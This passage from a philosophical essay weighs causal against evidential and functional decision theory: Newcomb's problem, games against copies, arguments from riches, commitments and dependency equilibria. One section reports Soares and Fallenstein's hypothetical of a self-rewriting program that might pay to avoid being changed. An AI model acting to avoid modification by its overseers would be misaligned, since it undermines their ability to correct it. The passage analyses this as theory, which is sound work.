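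Fusco replies that a causal decision theorist doesn't need a single set of probabilities for both bets. The theorist's expectations about her own act change as she deliberates, and how they change depends on the prizes on offer. She can therefore start with the same probabilities for both bets and end with different ones.

She illustrates this with a woman in Hoboken, New Jersey, who can stay there or take a free bus to Secaucus. A very good predictor has already predicted her choice, and the woman initially gives a probability of 0.75 to the prediction that she will stay. In one problem, the predictor has left $10 in Hoboken if the prediction was that she would stay, or $15 in Secaucus if it was that she would go. Staying is initially worth $7.50 and going $3.75, so on Skyrms's rules she becomes increasingly confident that she will stay. In another problem, she gets $20 wherever she goes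 if the predictor expected her to stay, and there is $5 in Secaucus whatever the prediction was. Going is always better by $5, so she becomes confident that she will go. She chooses differently in the two problems despite starting with the same probabilities, although her probabilities differ by the end.

If she faces both problems at once, her payoffs are the sums of the separate ones. Staying pays $30 or nothing, depending on the prediction, and going pays $25 or $20. Neither choice dominates, so CDT doesn't require either in advance. Fusco says the same about combining the law bet and the history bet. Once the stake on the laws is more than the $1,000 for keeping her hand down, the combined problem is no longer a Newcomb problem.

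The reply works for the New Jersey problems, where every prize depends on a prediction, but it is less clear that it works for the law bet. Fusco's own rule for causal supposition holds the past fixed, and for the sake of argument she accepts Elga's assumption about the two impossible combinations. On these terms, if the agent raised her hand, she would win the law bet only if the start was favourable. If she kept it down, she would win whenever the start was favourable and perhaps in other cases too. Raising her hand is therefore never better, whatever she expects of herself, so a change in her expectations can't give her a reason to bet on the theory.

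She can avoid this by rejecting Elga's assumption. If she gives some probability to keeping her hand down after a favourable start even though the theory is true, she can hold both the laws and the past fixed, and CDT gives the answers she wanted in both bets. Fusco does something similar in a version of the New Jersey problem where the woman is certain of determinism but still treats the prediction as independent of her choice. Harper defends the same step for an exact copy by keeping the mismatched outcomes in the table. The drawback is also the same, since she compares her acts using combinations she knows can't occur.

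Joyce gave a different answer in a 2016 review of Ahmed's book. According to Fusco, he says that if the theory is true, the agent isn't really facing a decision, because one of her apparent options is impossible for her. She can therefore ignore that case and consider only what to do if the theory is false. This gives a clear answer when the two bets are combined, since keeping her hand down then dominates. But if she followed the same advice for the law bet alone, she would bet against a theory that she is 99% sure is true. If she followed it when facing a deterministic copy, she would choose as if the copying might have failed.

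Fusco denies that her view commits her to saying that the agent could have changed the past or the laws. In 2016 the philosopher Cian Dorr asked whether the past or the laws would have been different if he had blinked a moment ago, supposing that he didn't blink and that determinism is true. Either answer sounds strange, but everyone who believes in determinism has to address the question, because it arises for every ordinary act and not only for unusual bets. The answer usually makes no difference to what anyone should do, but it does when the agent's prize depends on the laws, the distant past or an exact copy.

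### When the match is only probable

The simple symmetry argument fails against a near-copy, because mismatches can occur. Leslie thinks this changes little, because quasi-causing, like causing, can be unreliable. He would still stay silent if the actor imitated him only 92% of the time, and he thinks he should do the same if the computer matched him that often. Staying silent would then be worth 920,000 minutes and confessing 81,000. With these payoffs he would stay silent even if the computer failed to match him 49% of the time, when staying silent would be worth 510,000 minutes and confessing 491,000.

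He also applies this to elections. A single vote almost never decides the result, but a voter may quasi-cause many similar people to vote too. He admits that some of them will support the other party, so what matters is whether her party's supporters resemble her more closely than the other party's do. A causal decision theorist will object, as before, that the other voters would have turned out or stayed at home whatever she did.

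Leslie also says it makes no difference why the computer is sometimes wrong. He would treat a computer that fails 8% of the time because of random changes in voltage the same as one that fails equally often because its model of him is crude. But the reason for the errors affects how hard it is for a causal decision theorist to say what would have happened if she had acted differently.

Suppose that the world isn't deterministic and that each player's choice depends partly on a chance event in her own brain. A player who defects can then imagine that her chance event turned out differently and she cooperated, while the near-copy's choice stayed the same. She can imagine this without supposing that a law of nature was broken, that the past before the chance event was different, or that the description of the game was false. In this case, CDT compares only outcomes that could really have occurred.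 The dispute is then about whether players should use that comparison to choose, and neither the deletion proposal nor the puzzle about determinism strengthens the case against it.

Suppose that the world is deterministic and the player is only unsure how good the copying was. There is a 90% chance that she faces an exact copy with the same inputs and a 10% chance that she faces someone who will do the opposite. The match probability is still 0.9, but if she faces the exact copy, a mismatch is as impossible as before. If she then imagines a change that affects only her, she is no longer imagining that the two have the same inputs. Her uncertainty doesn't remove the difficulty, and Elga's dilemma doesn't require certainty either. If the agent thinks that the deterministic theory is more likely to be true than false, she can't hold both its probability and the past fixed while giving no weight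 to the impossible combinations.

Carlsmith thinks the case for cooperating also holds when the players differ slightly, such as when one wears a red hat and the other a blue one, as long as their choices remain strongly correlated. Other differences might weaken the correlation. If one twin sees a light indicating that the other has already chosen, she might start to think she can't affect the other's choice and defect for that reason. The other twin, who saw no light, might have cooperated. Before relying on the correlation, a player therefore needs to know whether it still holds for someone with her information and reasoning.

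## Does it count against causal decision theory that its followers earn less?

Two causal decision theorists who are copies of each other earn 100 each in the token game, while two copies who cooperate earn 200 each. All four care only about money and can work out these sums before they play. According to the argument from riches, CDT must be mistaken because its followers predictably earn less than others who want the same thing. Philosophers call this the "why ain'cha rich?" argument, after the taunt "if you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?"

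Defenders of CDT compare players who face the same opponent. Whether that opponent cooperates or defects, a defector earns 100 more than a cooperator.

Both comparisons are correct, as an example shows. Suppose 1,000 pairs of near-copies play the game, and the probability q that the two players in a pair make the same choice is 0.9. Both players cooperate in 450 pairs, both defect in 450, and the players choose differently in the remaining 100.

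| | Met a cooperator | Met a defector | Average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1,000 players who cooperated** | 900 earned 200 | 100 earned 0 | 180 |
| **1,000 players who defected** | 100 earned 300 | 900 earned 100 | 120 |

Cooperators earned 180 on average and defectors earned 120. But among players who met a cooperator, defectors earned 100 more than cooperators, and the same was true among players who met a defector. The averages are the values of cooperating and defecting under EDT, and the difference of 100 is the advantage of defecting under CDT. People who already accept one of the theories will therefore tend to prefer the comparison that matches it.

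Exact copies always choose the same way, so nobody defects against a cooperator, and a defender of CDT can't point to anyone who earned more by doing so. She has to rely on a claim about what a player would have earned by choosing differently.

### Riches reserved for the irrational

The classic replies to the argument concern Newcomb's problem. Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, answers that people like him, who take both boxes, never had the option of a million, because the opaque box was already empty when they chose. "The riches were reserved for the irrational", he writes. He quotes Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who concluded in 1978 that if someone predicts behaviour well and richly rewards the irrationality she predicts, irrational people will be rich. Lewis prefers the word "pre-rewarded", since "rewarded" might suggest that taking one box causes the money to be there.

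James Joyce gave another influential reply in 1999. As Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) summarise it in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, a follower of CDT makes the best of her situation whether or not the million is in the box, and a follower of EDT doesn't. Schwarz, in *Why ain'cha rich?*, a blog post that borrows Lewis's title, points out that someone who took one box and found the million could have had $1,001,000 by taking both, while someone who took both and found only the thousand would have had nothing if she had taken one. Schwarz compares the argument from riches to advising people to fly first class because everyone who does so is rich.

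Lewis hoped to prove that even people who take one box must accept his moral that, whatever rationality turns out to be, a good enough predictor should be able to make irrational people rich. He decided that the proof fails. Suppose the predictor announces that she will leave the million only for people she expects to make the choice that EDT calls irrational. If that choice were taking one box, people who took one box would almost certainly find the million and people who took both would not. EDT would then recommend taking one box, so taking one box wouldn't be the irrational choice. The same contradiction arises if the irrational choice is taking both.

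The two choices can't be equally good either. To make up for the lost thousand, the million would have to be 0.1 percentage points more likely for someone who takes one box. But the predictor's policy is to leave no million for anyone if neither choice is irrational, so the probability would be close to zero for both.

No predictor could carry out this policy. An evidential decision theorist therefore never expects people to get rich by choosing what she considers irrational, so she can consistently keep treating riches as a sign of rationality. Lewis calls the result a standoff. His reply shows that someone who already accepts CDT needn't be troubled by her poverty, but it gives an evidential decision theorist no reason to accept CDT.

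### Poor opportunities without a predictor

The point about opportunities also applies to copies. A causal decision theorist who meets her copy faces a defector, so she can get only 0 by cooperating or 100 by defecting, and she defects. A cooperator who meets her copy gets 200 by cooperating, when she could have had 300 by defecting.

In the token game, a causal decision theorist can't so easily complain that someone is rewarding irrationality. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor decides who finds the million, so a person who takes both boxes can blame the predictor's policy for her small winnings. Schwarz imagines a dinner at which the host offers known followers of CDT a five-star menu and known followers of EDT a choice of rotten rat meat or stale bread. The quality of the meals is obviously no evidence for or against either theory. In the token game, however, everyone plays for the same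 payoffs, and nobody examines the players' reasoning. A causal decision theorist has poor opportunities only because her copy followed CDT too.

This makes it harder for her to say that she was unlucky, but her defence requires only that she had no influence over what the copy did. Two strangers who follow CDT also make each other poorer, and Soares himself doesn't think this is necessarily a fault in the theory. If it is a fault when the players are copies, it must be because copies are certain to make the same choice. The difference in earnings doesn't explain why a player should take that into account when she chooses.

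The commenter on the Minding Our Way essay who thought it unfair to compare earnings describes each game as played against an opponent who runs a certain program and believes the player does too. He then puts different players against the same opponent. His example of a theory that cooperates is timeless decision theory, an earlier proposal by Yudkowsky.

| Opponent's program | Player follows CDT | Player follows timeless decision theory |
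|---|---|---|
| CDT | 100 | 100 |
| Timeless decision theory | 300 | 200 |

The player who follows CDT never earns less than the other player in this table, and she earns more against the cooperative program. But she gets her 300 only because her opponent wrongly believes it faces a copy. If it knew the truth, it would have no reason to cooperate, and she would get 100.

Soares and the commenter disagree about what it means for two people to be in the same situation. Soares assumes that each player faces her own copy, so the two players must have different opponents. The commenter has to drop that assumption to give them the same opponent.

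Schwarz thinks all arguments from riches depend on which people count as being in the same situation. He would count two people as being in the same situation only if the relevant facts outside their control are the same, and here those facts include what the opponent does. Ahmed, who defends a version of the argument from riches, would group people by the information they have when they choose. All players who know that they face an exact copy are then in the same group, and the cooperators among them are richer. Schwarz says that neither he nor Ahmed can justify his own grouping without assuming what is in dispute, and he concludes that arguments from riches always beg the question.

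### Fair problems

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a situation can reward a bad theory, and they try to say when earnings are a good test. Suppose a reliable predictor gives money only to people who follow "alphabetical decision theory", which tells them to choose whichever act comes first in the alphabet. Those people will do well, but this doesn't make the rule a good one. Yudkowsky and Soares say we know independently that it is bad, because it gives terrible advice almost everywhere else. They think it would beg the question to dismiss a new theory in the same way before anyone has shown that it is irrational.

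Yudkowsky and Soares call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on what she does, or would do, in that problem. It would be unfair to scan people's brains and punish those who follow causal decision theory. But the predictor in Newcomb's problem responds only to the choice it predicts, however the person reaches it, and anyone who predictably takes one box finds the million. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that their own theory, functional decision theory, does at least as well as its rivals in every fair problem they have been able to construct.

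The token game against an exact copy seems fair by this standard. A player gets 200 if she cooperates and 100 if she defects, whatever theory led her to that choice. But a causal decision theorist can object to the word "depends". In the causal sense, the player's earnings depend on both her act and the copy's, and she can't influence the copy's. Her earnings depend on her behaviour alone only if the copy's choice depends on hers in the wider, logical sense that FDT uses. Someone who denies that this kind of dependence should guide choices has no reason to accept the game as a fair test of CDT.

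Yudkowsky and Soares also admit they have no formal definition of fairness. They imagine someone who has a copy of Fiona, a follower of FDT, and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. Fiona always loses this game, while Carl, who follows CDT, might win. The punishment depends only on behaviour, yet the game seems unfair to Fiona. They think we should compare her result with Carl's in a similar game against a copy of Carl. But they don't know a general way to turn a problem that is unfair to one theory into the corresponding problem for another.

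The comparison between pairs of copies already relies on such a conversion. Carl plays against Carl's copy and Fiona against Fiona's copy, and Yudkowsky and Soares treat the two games as the same problem. The commenter would have Carl and Fiona play against the same program. A formal definition of fairness might settle which comparison to use, but only if it didn't assume either side's view of dependence.

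### When evidential decision theorists end up poorer

If wealth is a sign of rationality, it should count against any decision theory that its followers predictably lose money. Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, dismisses this argument against causal decision theory, partly because followers of evidential decision theory can also end up poorer.

In his main example, Mary bets repeatedly on baseball games between the Yankees and the Red Sox. The Yankees win 90% of the time. Each time, she must choose one of two bets:

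| | Yankees win | Red Sox win |
|---|---|---|
| **Bet on the Yankees** | wins $1 | loses $2 |
| **Bet on the Red Sox** | loses $1 | wins $2 |

Just before Mary chooses, a perfect predictor tells her whether she will win her bet. If he says she will win, EDT values a bet on the Yankees at $1 and a bet on the Red Sox at $2. If he says she will lose, it values them at −$2 and −$1 respectively. Mary therefore bets on the Red Sox every time and loses an average of 70 cents a game.

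A causal decision theorist ignores the announcement because she has no influence over who wins. She keeps her 90% confidence in the Yankees, bets on them every time, and gains an average of 70 cents per bet.

Arntzenius has to assume that the causal decision theorist has no opinion about which bet she will choose. If she were sure she would bet on the Yankees and were told that she would lose, she could infer that the Red Sox would win, and she would want to switch. But if she then became sure she would bet on the Red Sox, the same announcement would imply that the Yankees would win, and she would want to switch back. Her choice would be unstable, like the man's choice of city in Death in Damascus.

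In his other example, people can see what is in both of Newcomb's boxes before they choose, and the predictor fills the first box only for people who will take it alone even when they see money in the second. Followers of CDT and followers of EDT both take everything they see, so they find the first box empty. People who leave visible money behind find both boxes full and get richer. Arntzenius calls these people insane and says their riches hardly show that they are more rational. Followers of FDT would take only the first box, so Yudkowsky and Soares would draw the opposite conclusion from the same result.

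Ahmed and Huw Price replied in 2012 that Arntzenius averages Mary's earnings over the wrong group of bets. Schwarz describes a similar reply from Ahmed's later book. An outcome is foreseeable in Ahmed's sense only if the agent can predict it from what she knows when she chooses. Once Mary knows she will win, she can expect $2 from the Red Sox and only $1 from the Yankees, so betting on the Red Sox isn't foreseeably worse. Similarly, someone who sees that a box is empty can't foresee getting a fortune from it.

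This reply lets Ahmed keep using the argument from riches against CDT in the game with a near-copy. A player who knows that q is 0.9 can expect to earn 180 if she cooperates and 120 if she defects. But Schwarz objects that Ahmed is now judging each act by the earnings to expect given that act, which is what EDT tells people to do. The argument then assumes EDT and can't be used to support it. The argument originally appealed to people because anyone could see who had more money, but anyone can also see that Mary keeps losing.

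Other philosophers have looked for a measure of success that suits CDT. In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* (2019), Ian Wells accepts the reply about opportunities, then argues that the argument from riches works against EDT in a new problem. In *Riches and Rationality*, Gallow has Erica, who takes one box, debate Chloe, who takes two. Chloe concludes that creating wealth in the long run, rather than having it, is a sign of rationality.

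If creating wealth means adding to what one would otherwise have had, a defector in the token game creates 100 for herself every time, even when she leaves with less than a cooperator. This measure relies on the same claims about what would have happened that CDT uses, so someone who rejects those claims won't accept it as a neutral test. Chloe also replaces standard CDT with a new causal theory to connect rational choice with long-run riches.

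### Buying a box at an expected loss

Oesterheld and Conitzer think a case in which a causal decision theorist volunteers to lose money would be more convincing. The token game isn't such a case, because someone who expects to defect against her exact copy expects to earn 100 and so wouldn't pay more than that to play. Likewise, someone who expects to find the opaque box empty in Newcomb's problem wouldn't pay more than $1,000 to play.

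They describe a problem called Adversarial Offer, in which a buyer can purchase one of two boxes for $1 or keep his money. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not buy. Both believe her prediction has a 75% chance of being right. Whichever box he buys has only a 25% chance of containing the $3, so he pays $1 for something worth 75 cents on average.

A causal decision theorist still buys a box. He can't affect yesterday's prediction, so he doesn't treat his own choice as evidence about the contents. He knows that the seller left at most one box empty, so the probabilities he gives to each box being full add up to at least 1. He therefore thinks at least one box has a 0.5 or higher probability of being full. He values that box at $1.50 or more and pays $1 for it. Once he has paid, he agrees with the seller that it is probably empty.

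This loss is hard to blame on poor opportunities, since at least one box was full and the buyer could have gained $2 by choosing it. He could also have avoided any loss by walking away. Someone who reliably declines to buy usually has even better opportunities, because the seller will probably have filled both boxes. She buys neither and still ends up 25 cents better off on average than the causal decision theorist.

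The problem is also difficult for someone who compares only people facing the same facts. Suppose the seller can tell that a follower of CDT will buy a box, and is only ever wrong about which one. When the first box is empty and the second is full, followers of CDT buy the empty box 75% of the time and lose an average of 25 cents, while people who buy nothing lose nothing. So holding fixed what the player can't influence doesn't favour CDT here, as it did in the token game.

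A second version makes the loss certain. On Monday the buyer learns that he will face the offer on Tuesday, and the seller, who has already made her prediction, says he can avoid Tuesday's offer by paying 20 cents. He knows he will buy a box on Tuesday if he gets the chance, and he expects to lose 25 cents on it. So he pays the 20 cents, although he could have kept all his money by refusing both offers.

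Oesterheld and Conitzer argue that the seller needs to predict the buyer only slightly better than chance. This answers a defender of CDT who might object that nobody could predict the buyer well enough. If the seller is right 55% of the time, she can put $2.10 instead of $3 in each box she fills. The buyer then values at least one box at $1.05 or more, while the seller expects to pay out about 95 cents for each dollar she receives. If the buyer is a deterministic program, she can predict its choice perfectly by running a copy.

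He might also toss a coin that she can't predict. But CDT never gives him a reason to prefer the coin to whichever box looks better, and the seller could remove the money if she saw him using a coin. Choosing only ratifiable acts doesn't help either. If he assumes that he will buy one box, the other looks better, and if he assumes that he will buy neither, both look worth buying.

Oesterheld and Conitzer call Adversarial Offer a devastating counterexample to orthodox CDT. It has less bearing on whether to defect against a copy, because they also describe a revised causal theory that avoids the loss. In that theory, the buyer considers several sets of probabilities instead of one, including one on which the first box is probably empty and another on which the second probably is. He judges each act by the set on which it does worst, so each box looks like a bad purchase and he buys neither.

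In the token game, the same rule recommends defecting. If the probability p that the other player cooperates could be anything from 0 to 1, the worst case is 0 for cooperating and 100 for defecting. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that this version of CDT keeps the principle of dominance and still recommends taking both of Newcomb's boxes. A causal decision theorist could therefore learn from her losses in Adversarial Offer and still think she should defect against a copy.

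### Correlated encounters in evolution

Comparing the earnings of different types of player makes obvious sense in evolution, where the types that earn more leave more descendants. In *Evolution of the Social Contract* (1996), Brian Skyrms considers populations in which individuals meet their own type more often than they would by chance. Let e be the share of meetings that are always with one's own type, and let the remaining meetings be random. If x is the share of cooperators in the population, a cooperator meets another cooperator with probability e + (1 − e)x, and a defector meets a cooperator with probability (1 − e)x. With the payoffs of the token game, their average earnings are

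Cooperators: 200 × (e + (1 − e)x)

Defectors: 100 + 200 × (1 − e)x

The terms that contain x are the same on both lines, so cooperators earn 200e − 100 more than defectors. Cooperators therefore outgrow defectors whenever e is above 0.5, regardless of how common cooperators are.

| e | Cooperators' average if x = 0.5 | Defectors' average if x = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 200 |
| 0.4 | 140 | 160 |
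| 0.5 | 150 | 150 |
| 0.6 | 160 | 140 |
| 1 | 200 | 100 |

If e is 0.6 and each type grows in proportion to its earnings, cooperators who start as half the population make up about 53% of the next generation and 57% of the one after.

Natural selection favours cooperators above the same threshold at which an evidential decision theorist would cooperate, if she treats her act as evidence about which type she belongs to. In the evolutionary model, a cooperator's chance of meeting a cooperator is e higher than a defector's. Against a near-copy, the corresponding difference is q − (1 − q), or 2q − 1, which reaches 0.5 when q is 0.75.

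But this doesn't show that an individual cooperator chooses well. Cooperators do better as a type because they meet each other more often, but in every meeting a cooperator would have earned 100 more by defecting against the same partner. If others could see that she was about to defect and avoided her, her decision would affect whom she met, and CDT would take that into account. The model gives the rate at which types meet, but not whether an individual could change her partner by changing her act. It also applies to animals that inherit their behaviour and never deliberate, so a type can spread without anyone having made a rational choice.

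If one type of agent is more successful than others, that is a reason to produce more of that type. In his 2018 post *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz accepts that an engineer who wants an agent to earn as much as possible over its lifetime should consider which situations the agent's way of deciding will get it into. But he thinks the best design for a world like ours would be an agent that follows CDT and cares about others.

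Schwarz's own prisoner's dilemma is between Twinky and her clone. Each serves one year if both stay silent and five if both confess. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other serves ten. Schwarz says that if Twinky cares as much about her clone's sentence as about her own, staying silent becomes the dominant act. With these prison terms, silence is never worse for her than confessing, and it is better if her clone stays silent, because the two serve ten years in total if at least one confesses and two if neither does. Enough concern for the other player has the same effect in the token game.

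In Skyrms's model, caring players who follow CDT would earn just as much as selfish players who cooperate because they follow EDT. Both types would spread if e were above 0.5 and decline if it were below. Their success would be evidence that cooperating helps a type grow in that environment, but it couldn't show which decision theory they should follow.

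## Can a causal decision theorist arrange to cooperate with her copy?

A causal decision theorist can arrange to cooperate with her copy if she commits to it before she is copied. Suppose a machine will copy her on Monday, and she and the copy will play the token game on Friday. If she does nothing, both will defect and get 100 each. On Sunday, someone offers her a commitment to cooperate that the copy will inherit. If she accepts, both will cooperate and get 200 each. Accepting causes the copy's cooperation as well as her own, so CDT recommends it, and she should be willing to pay up to 100 for it.

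By Tuesday the copy already exists, and a commitment she makes then binds only her. It would lower her winnings by 100 whatever the copy does, so under CDT she should refuse. The copy gets the same offer, reasons the same way and refuses too, and on Friday both defect.

### What a commitment has to cause

Resolving on Sunday to cooperate would not be enough. If the player still follows CDT on Friday and can still defect, she will reconsider and defect. She needs a commitment that removes the option to defect, changes the payoffs or changes how she makes decisions.

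Changing the payoffs allows her to follow CDT from start to finish. Suppose she signs a contract on Sunday under which either player pays a fine of 101 for defecting. Cooperating then dominates defecting. Against a cooperator, a player gets 200 by cooperating and 199 by defecting. Against a defector, she gets nothing by cooperating and loses 1 by defecting.

The date matters only because it limits what she can affect. If she found a switch on Tuesday that would make both players cooperate, she would press it, because pressing it would cause her to get 200 instead of 100.

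A commitment can be worth making even if the copying is imperfect. Suppose the copy inherits it with probability r, and otherwise follows CDT and defects. If the player wants money for the original, committing is worth 200r and refusing is worth 100, so she should commit if r is above one half. Whether the commitment affects the near-copy depends on why the two are alike. A commitment on Sunday changes what the near-copy will do if the machine copies her way of making decisions. But if a childhood temperament has already settled what she and her twin will each do, a commitment she makes as an adult changes only her own act.

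Yudkowsky and Soares use a similar contrast to separate Newcomb's problem from the smoking lesion. Before the prediction, a causal decision theorist would gladly bind herself to take only one box, because this would cause the predictor to fill it, but she would not bind herself to give up smoking, because this would do nothing to prevent the cancer.

In the comments on the essay from Minding Our Way, one participant illustrates the difference between the two moments with a bet. A reader submits a program that outputs either "give" or "keep". The organiser runs it against itself in the token trade and pays the reader only what the first run earns. The participant asks whether the reader would pay $150 to play. Another participant points out that a causal decision theorist would happily play and win, because she would be choosing as the programmer and not as one of the two runs.

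### A program that rewrites itself

Soares and Fallenstein apply the contrast to a program that can change its own decision procedure. It can do so once before someone copies it, and each of the two resulting programs can do so once afterwards. With their payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, CDT recommends that the program rewrite itself to cooperate before the copying, because it will then get 2 instead of 1. If the program misses that opportunity, CDT recommends against changing later, because each program would then treat the other's decision as independent of its own.

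The program's goal stays the same throughout. Only the facts it holds fixed when it compares its options change, and after the copying they include what the other program will do.

Soares and Fallenstein use this to answer the suggestion that designers needn't worry about decision theory because an intelligent program would correct its own mistakes. A program that follows CDT has a reason to change, but they argue that it would not become one that cooperates with every copy of itself. It would adopt the rule of doing whatever would have been best, by causal standards, at the moment of the change. The program and its copy will then cooperate if the copy was made after that moment but defect if it was made before, even if both have since adopted the new rule.

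Their example of the harm this could do involves blackmail. A researcher can release a virus that will cost her and the program $150 million each unless the program pays her $100 million. She can predict what the program will do from its code, and will release the virus only if she is confident that it will pay. If the program can commit to refusing before she gets the code, CDT recommends making that commitment, because she will then foresee the refusal and not release the virus.

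In a version that Soares and Fallenstein call Retro Blackmail, the researcher already has the program's original code when it gets the chance to commit, so CDT treats her prediction as something the program can't affect. If the program expects her to release the virus anyway, it expects to lose $150 million by refusing and $100 million by paying, so a commitment to refuse looks $50 million worse than no commitment. Soares and Fallenstein say that the program might even pay $49 million to avoid being changed. The researcher can foresee this, so she releases the virus.

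The program is in the same position as the player on Tuesday. Someone who thinks the player is right to refuse the commitment can say that the program is right too, and that it was unlucky to meet a researcher who had its old code. Although the example gives designers a good reason not to build such a program, it doesn't give a convinced causal decision theorist any new reason to doubt the choice itself.

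### Should a theory endorse its own use?

Yudkowsky and Soares think that the correct decision theory should endorse its own use. CDT fails this test because it advises its followers to stop using it for problems that have not yet begun. Yudkowsky and Soares report that Burgess, in a 2004 paper, and Joyce, in a 2015 conversation, accept this result and hold that it can be rational to be inconsistent over time. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer to call a way of deciding rational only if our best theory of action endorses it.

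They also argue that if it is rational to commit to an act, it is rational to behave predictably as though one had already committed to it. Commitments require foresight and can cost money. Someone who follows FDT acts as she would have committed to act, so she gets the benefits of commitment without the foresight or expense.

A defender of CDT can question whether its advice is inconsistent, because on Sunday the player can cause both players to cooperate and on Tuesday she no longer can. Similarly, it isn't inconsistent to advise a traveller to take the nine o'clock train and then, at ten, when the train has left, to suggest the bus.

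The player's position is stranger than the traveller's, though. On Sunday she can foresee what she will believe and want on Friday, and she doesn't object to any of it, yet she would pay to stop herself from acting on it. This is because on Sunday she is choosing both her own act and her copy's, while on Friday she is choosing only her own. She would refuse a Sunday commitment that bound only the original and left the copy to defect, because on both days she prefers to defect when her choice settles only her own act.

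Failing the test can't be enough to refute a theory, because it is easy to invent a situation in which any given theory fails. One commenter on the essay from Minding Our Way imagines telling an agent that it will lose $1,000,000 for every day its code lacks a certain property. If the property is not following FDT, an FDT agent that wants money has a reason to stop following FDT. Yudkowsky and Soares could limit the test to problems they consider fair, but a causal decision theorist can dispute whether the game against a copy is fair. EDT has similar trouble with self-modification, according to Soares and Fallenstein, although not in this game. An evidential decision theorist who expects to meet an exact copy wants to cooperate on Sunday and still wants to on Friday.

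In the comments, Soares says that the real problem is the rule a CDT agent ends up with, rather than CDT's instability. The new rule is much more stable, but he thinks it is bad because it ignores correlations that are older than the change. Anyone who thinks it rational to defect on Tuesday will not think the new rule is bad, so the argument again depends on whether defecting then is rational.

### Rational dispositions and irrational acts

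Many defenders of CDT say that it can be rational to make oneself act irrationally. Derek Parfit gives an example in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), where he credits the idea to Thomas Schelling. A robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him irrational for a short time, then tells the robber that he loves his children and asks him to kill them. The robber can no longer use threats to get the safe open. It was rational to take the drug, but what the man says under its influence is still irrational.

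On this view, the player is rational on Sunday when she turns herself into someone who will cooperate. She will act irrationally on Friday and be richer for it. Lewis's account of Newcomb's problem similarly implies that if a predictor is going to reward irrational people in advance, a rational person who learns of this early enough should try to become irrational.

David Gauthier held the opposite view. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he argued that if it is rational to have a disposition, it is rational to act on it. He compared people who always do what is best for themselves with people who cooperate with anyone they expect to cooperate in return. If everyone can recognise everyone else's disposition, two cooperative people in the token game will get 200 each, while any other pair will get 100 each. The cooperative disposition is therefore worth having, and Gauthier concluded that someone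 who has it acts rationally when she cooperates, even though she could get 300 by defecting.

Parfit's robbery is a difficult case for this view. It is rational for the man to acquire his temporary disposition, but it is hard to believe that he is rational when he asks the robber to kill his children. In a 1994 paper, Gauthier added the condition that an agent should carry out a plan only if she can expect to do better by carrying it out than she would have done had she never adopted it. The player who commits on Sunday meets this condition, since she gets 200 instead of 100. Someone whose threat has failed may not, because carrying out the threat could leave her worse off than if she had never made it.

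This helps the player who has already committed, but not the one who first hears about the game on Tuesday. By then, acquiring a disposition to cooperate would leave her 100 worse off by causal standards. She could get a different answer by asking which disposition would have been best to have before the copying. But she can no longer affect both players, so she needs a reason to judge her dispositions from a time when she could.

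Soares and Fallenstein mention Gauthier's 1994 paper as a forerunner of policy selection, in which an agent chooses a plan for how to respond to each thing she might observe, and then follows it. They say that a version of CDT that chooses plans this way would refuse to pay the blackmailer in the ordinary case. It would still pay in Retro Blackmail, because it would still compare the plans by their causal effects. For the same reason, the player would not cooperate even if she chose a plan on Tuesday instead of an act.

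### Treating the decision as a cause

In *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn tries to show that a causal decision theorist can cooperate without changing her theory. He starts from the fact that an agent's beliefs, desires and intentions, which he calls her decision situation, cause her act. An ordinary causal model omits the decision situation because intervening on an act cuts the arrows that lead into it. Spohn includes the decision situation in a larger "reflexive" model.

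In Newcomb's problem, the predictor bases the prediction on whatever will lead the agent to her choice. The larger model can therefore have causal arrows running from the decision situation to both the act and the prediction. A decision situation that leads the agent to take only the opaque box also causes the predictor to fill it, so Spohn concludes that causal decision theorists should take one box.

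Spohn applies the same method to the toxin puzzle, which Gregory Kavka published in 1983. A billionaire offers someone a million dollars if, at midnight, he intends to drink a toxin the following afternoon. The toxin would make him ill for a day but do no lasting harm. The money will arrive before the afternoon, so by then he will have nothing to gain by drinking, and if he foresees this he will find it hard to form the intention. In Spohn's model, the state that leads him to drink also wins him the money, which can make drinking rational.

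For a player and her copy, the larger model could contain a single decision situation with arrows to both players' acts. Its causal effects are better if it leads to cooperation, since each player then gets 200, rather than the 100 each gets if it leads to defection.

The difficulty is again timing. If the shared decision situation comes before the copying and the player can still shape it, she is in the same position as on Sunday, and ordinary CDT gives the same advice. After the copying, each player has her own decision situation. A causal decision theorist will say that changing hers would leave the copy's unchanged, and that her act on Friday can't affect the earlier situation they shared. To recommend cooperating on Friday, Spohn must let her judge an act by the other effects of the act's causes, which Lewis and Harper would not accept as CDT. *Unboxing the Concepts in Newcomb's Paradox*,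 a reply to Spohn, also recommends taking one box, but by adding non-causal knowledge to the causal model, which is closer to Soares's idea of a logical connection.

Spohn also devised a type of equilibrium that allows cooperation. Spohn and Radzvilas contrast it with Nash equilibrium in *Dependency Equilibria Extending Nash Equilibria to Entangled Belief Systems*. Nash equilibrium assumes that the players' choices are causally independent, which game theorists take to imply that neither choice is evidence about the other. Spohn (2007) drops that implication in *Dependency Equilibria*. He says he had thought of the idea 24 years earlier and put it aside.

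A dependency equilibrium is a set of probabilities for the possible pairs of acts. For each player, every act a that she has some chance of performing must satisfy

Σ P(b | a) × U(a, b) ≥ Σ P(b | a′) × U(a′, b)

for every alternative a′. The sums run over the other player's acts b, and U is the player's payoff. In the token game, suppose that mutual cooperation and mutual defection each have probability 3/8 and the two mismatches each have probability 1/8. Whichever act a player considers, the other matches it with probability 0.75. Cooperating and defecting are both worth 150, so this is a dependency equilibrium.

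If both players are certain to cooperate, the probability of the other's act given defection is undefined. The definition therefore uses probabilities that approach certainty without reaching it. Suppose defection becomes ever rarer, but when one player defects, the other almost always does too. Defecting is then worth about 100 and cooperating about 200, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, since a rare cooperator might almost always meet a defector. Spohn points out that mutual cooperation is the Pareto-optimal equilibrium, meaning that no other equilibrium would make one player better off without making the other worse off.

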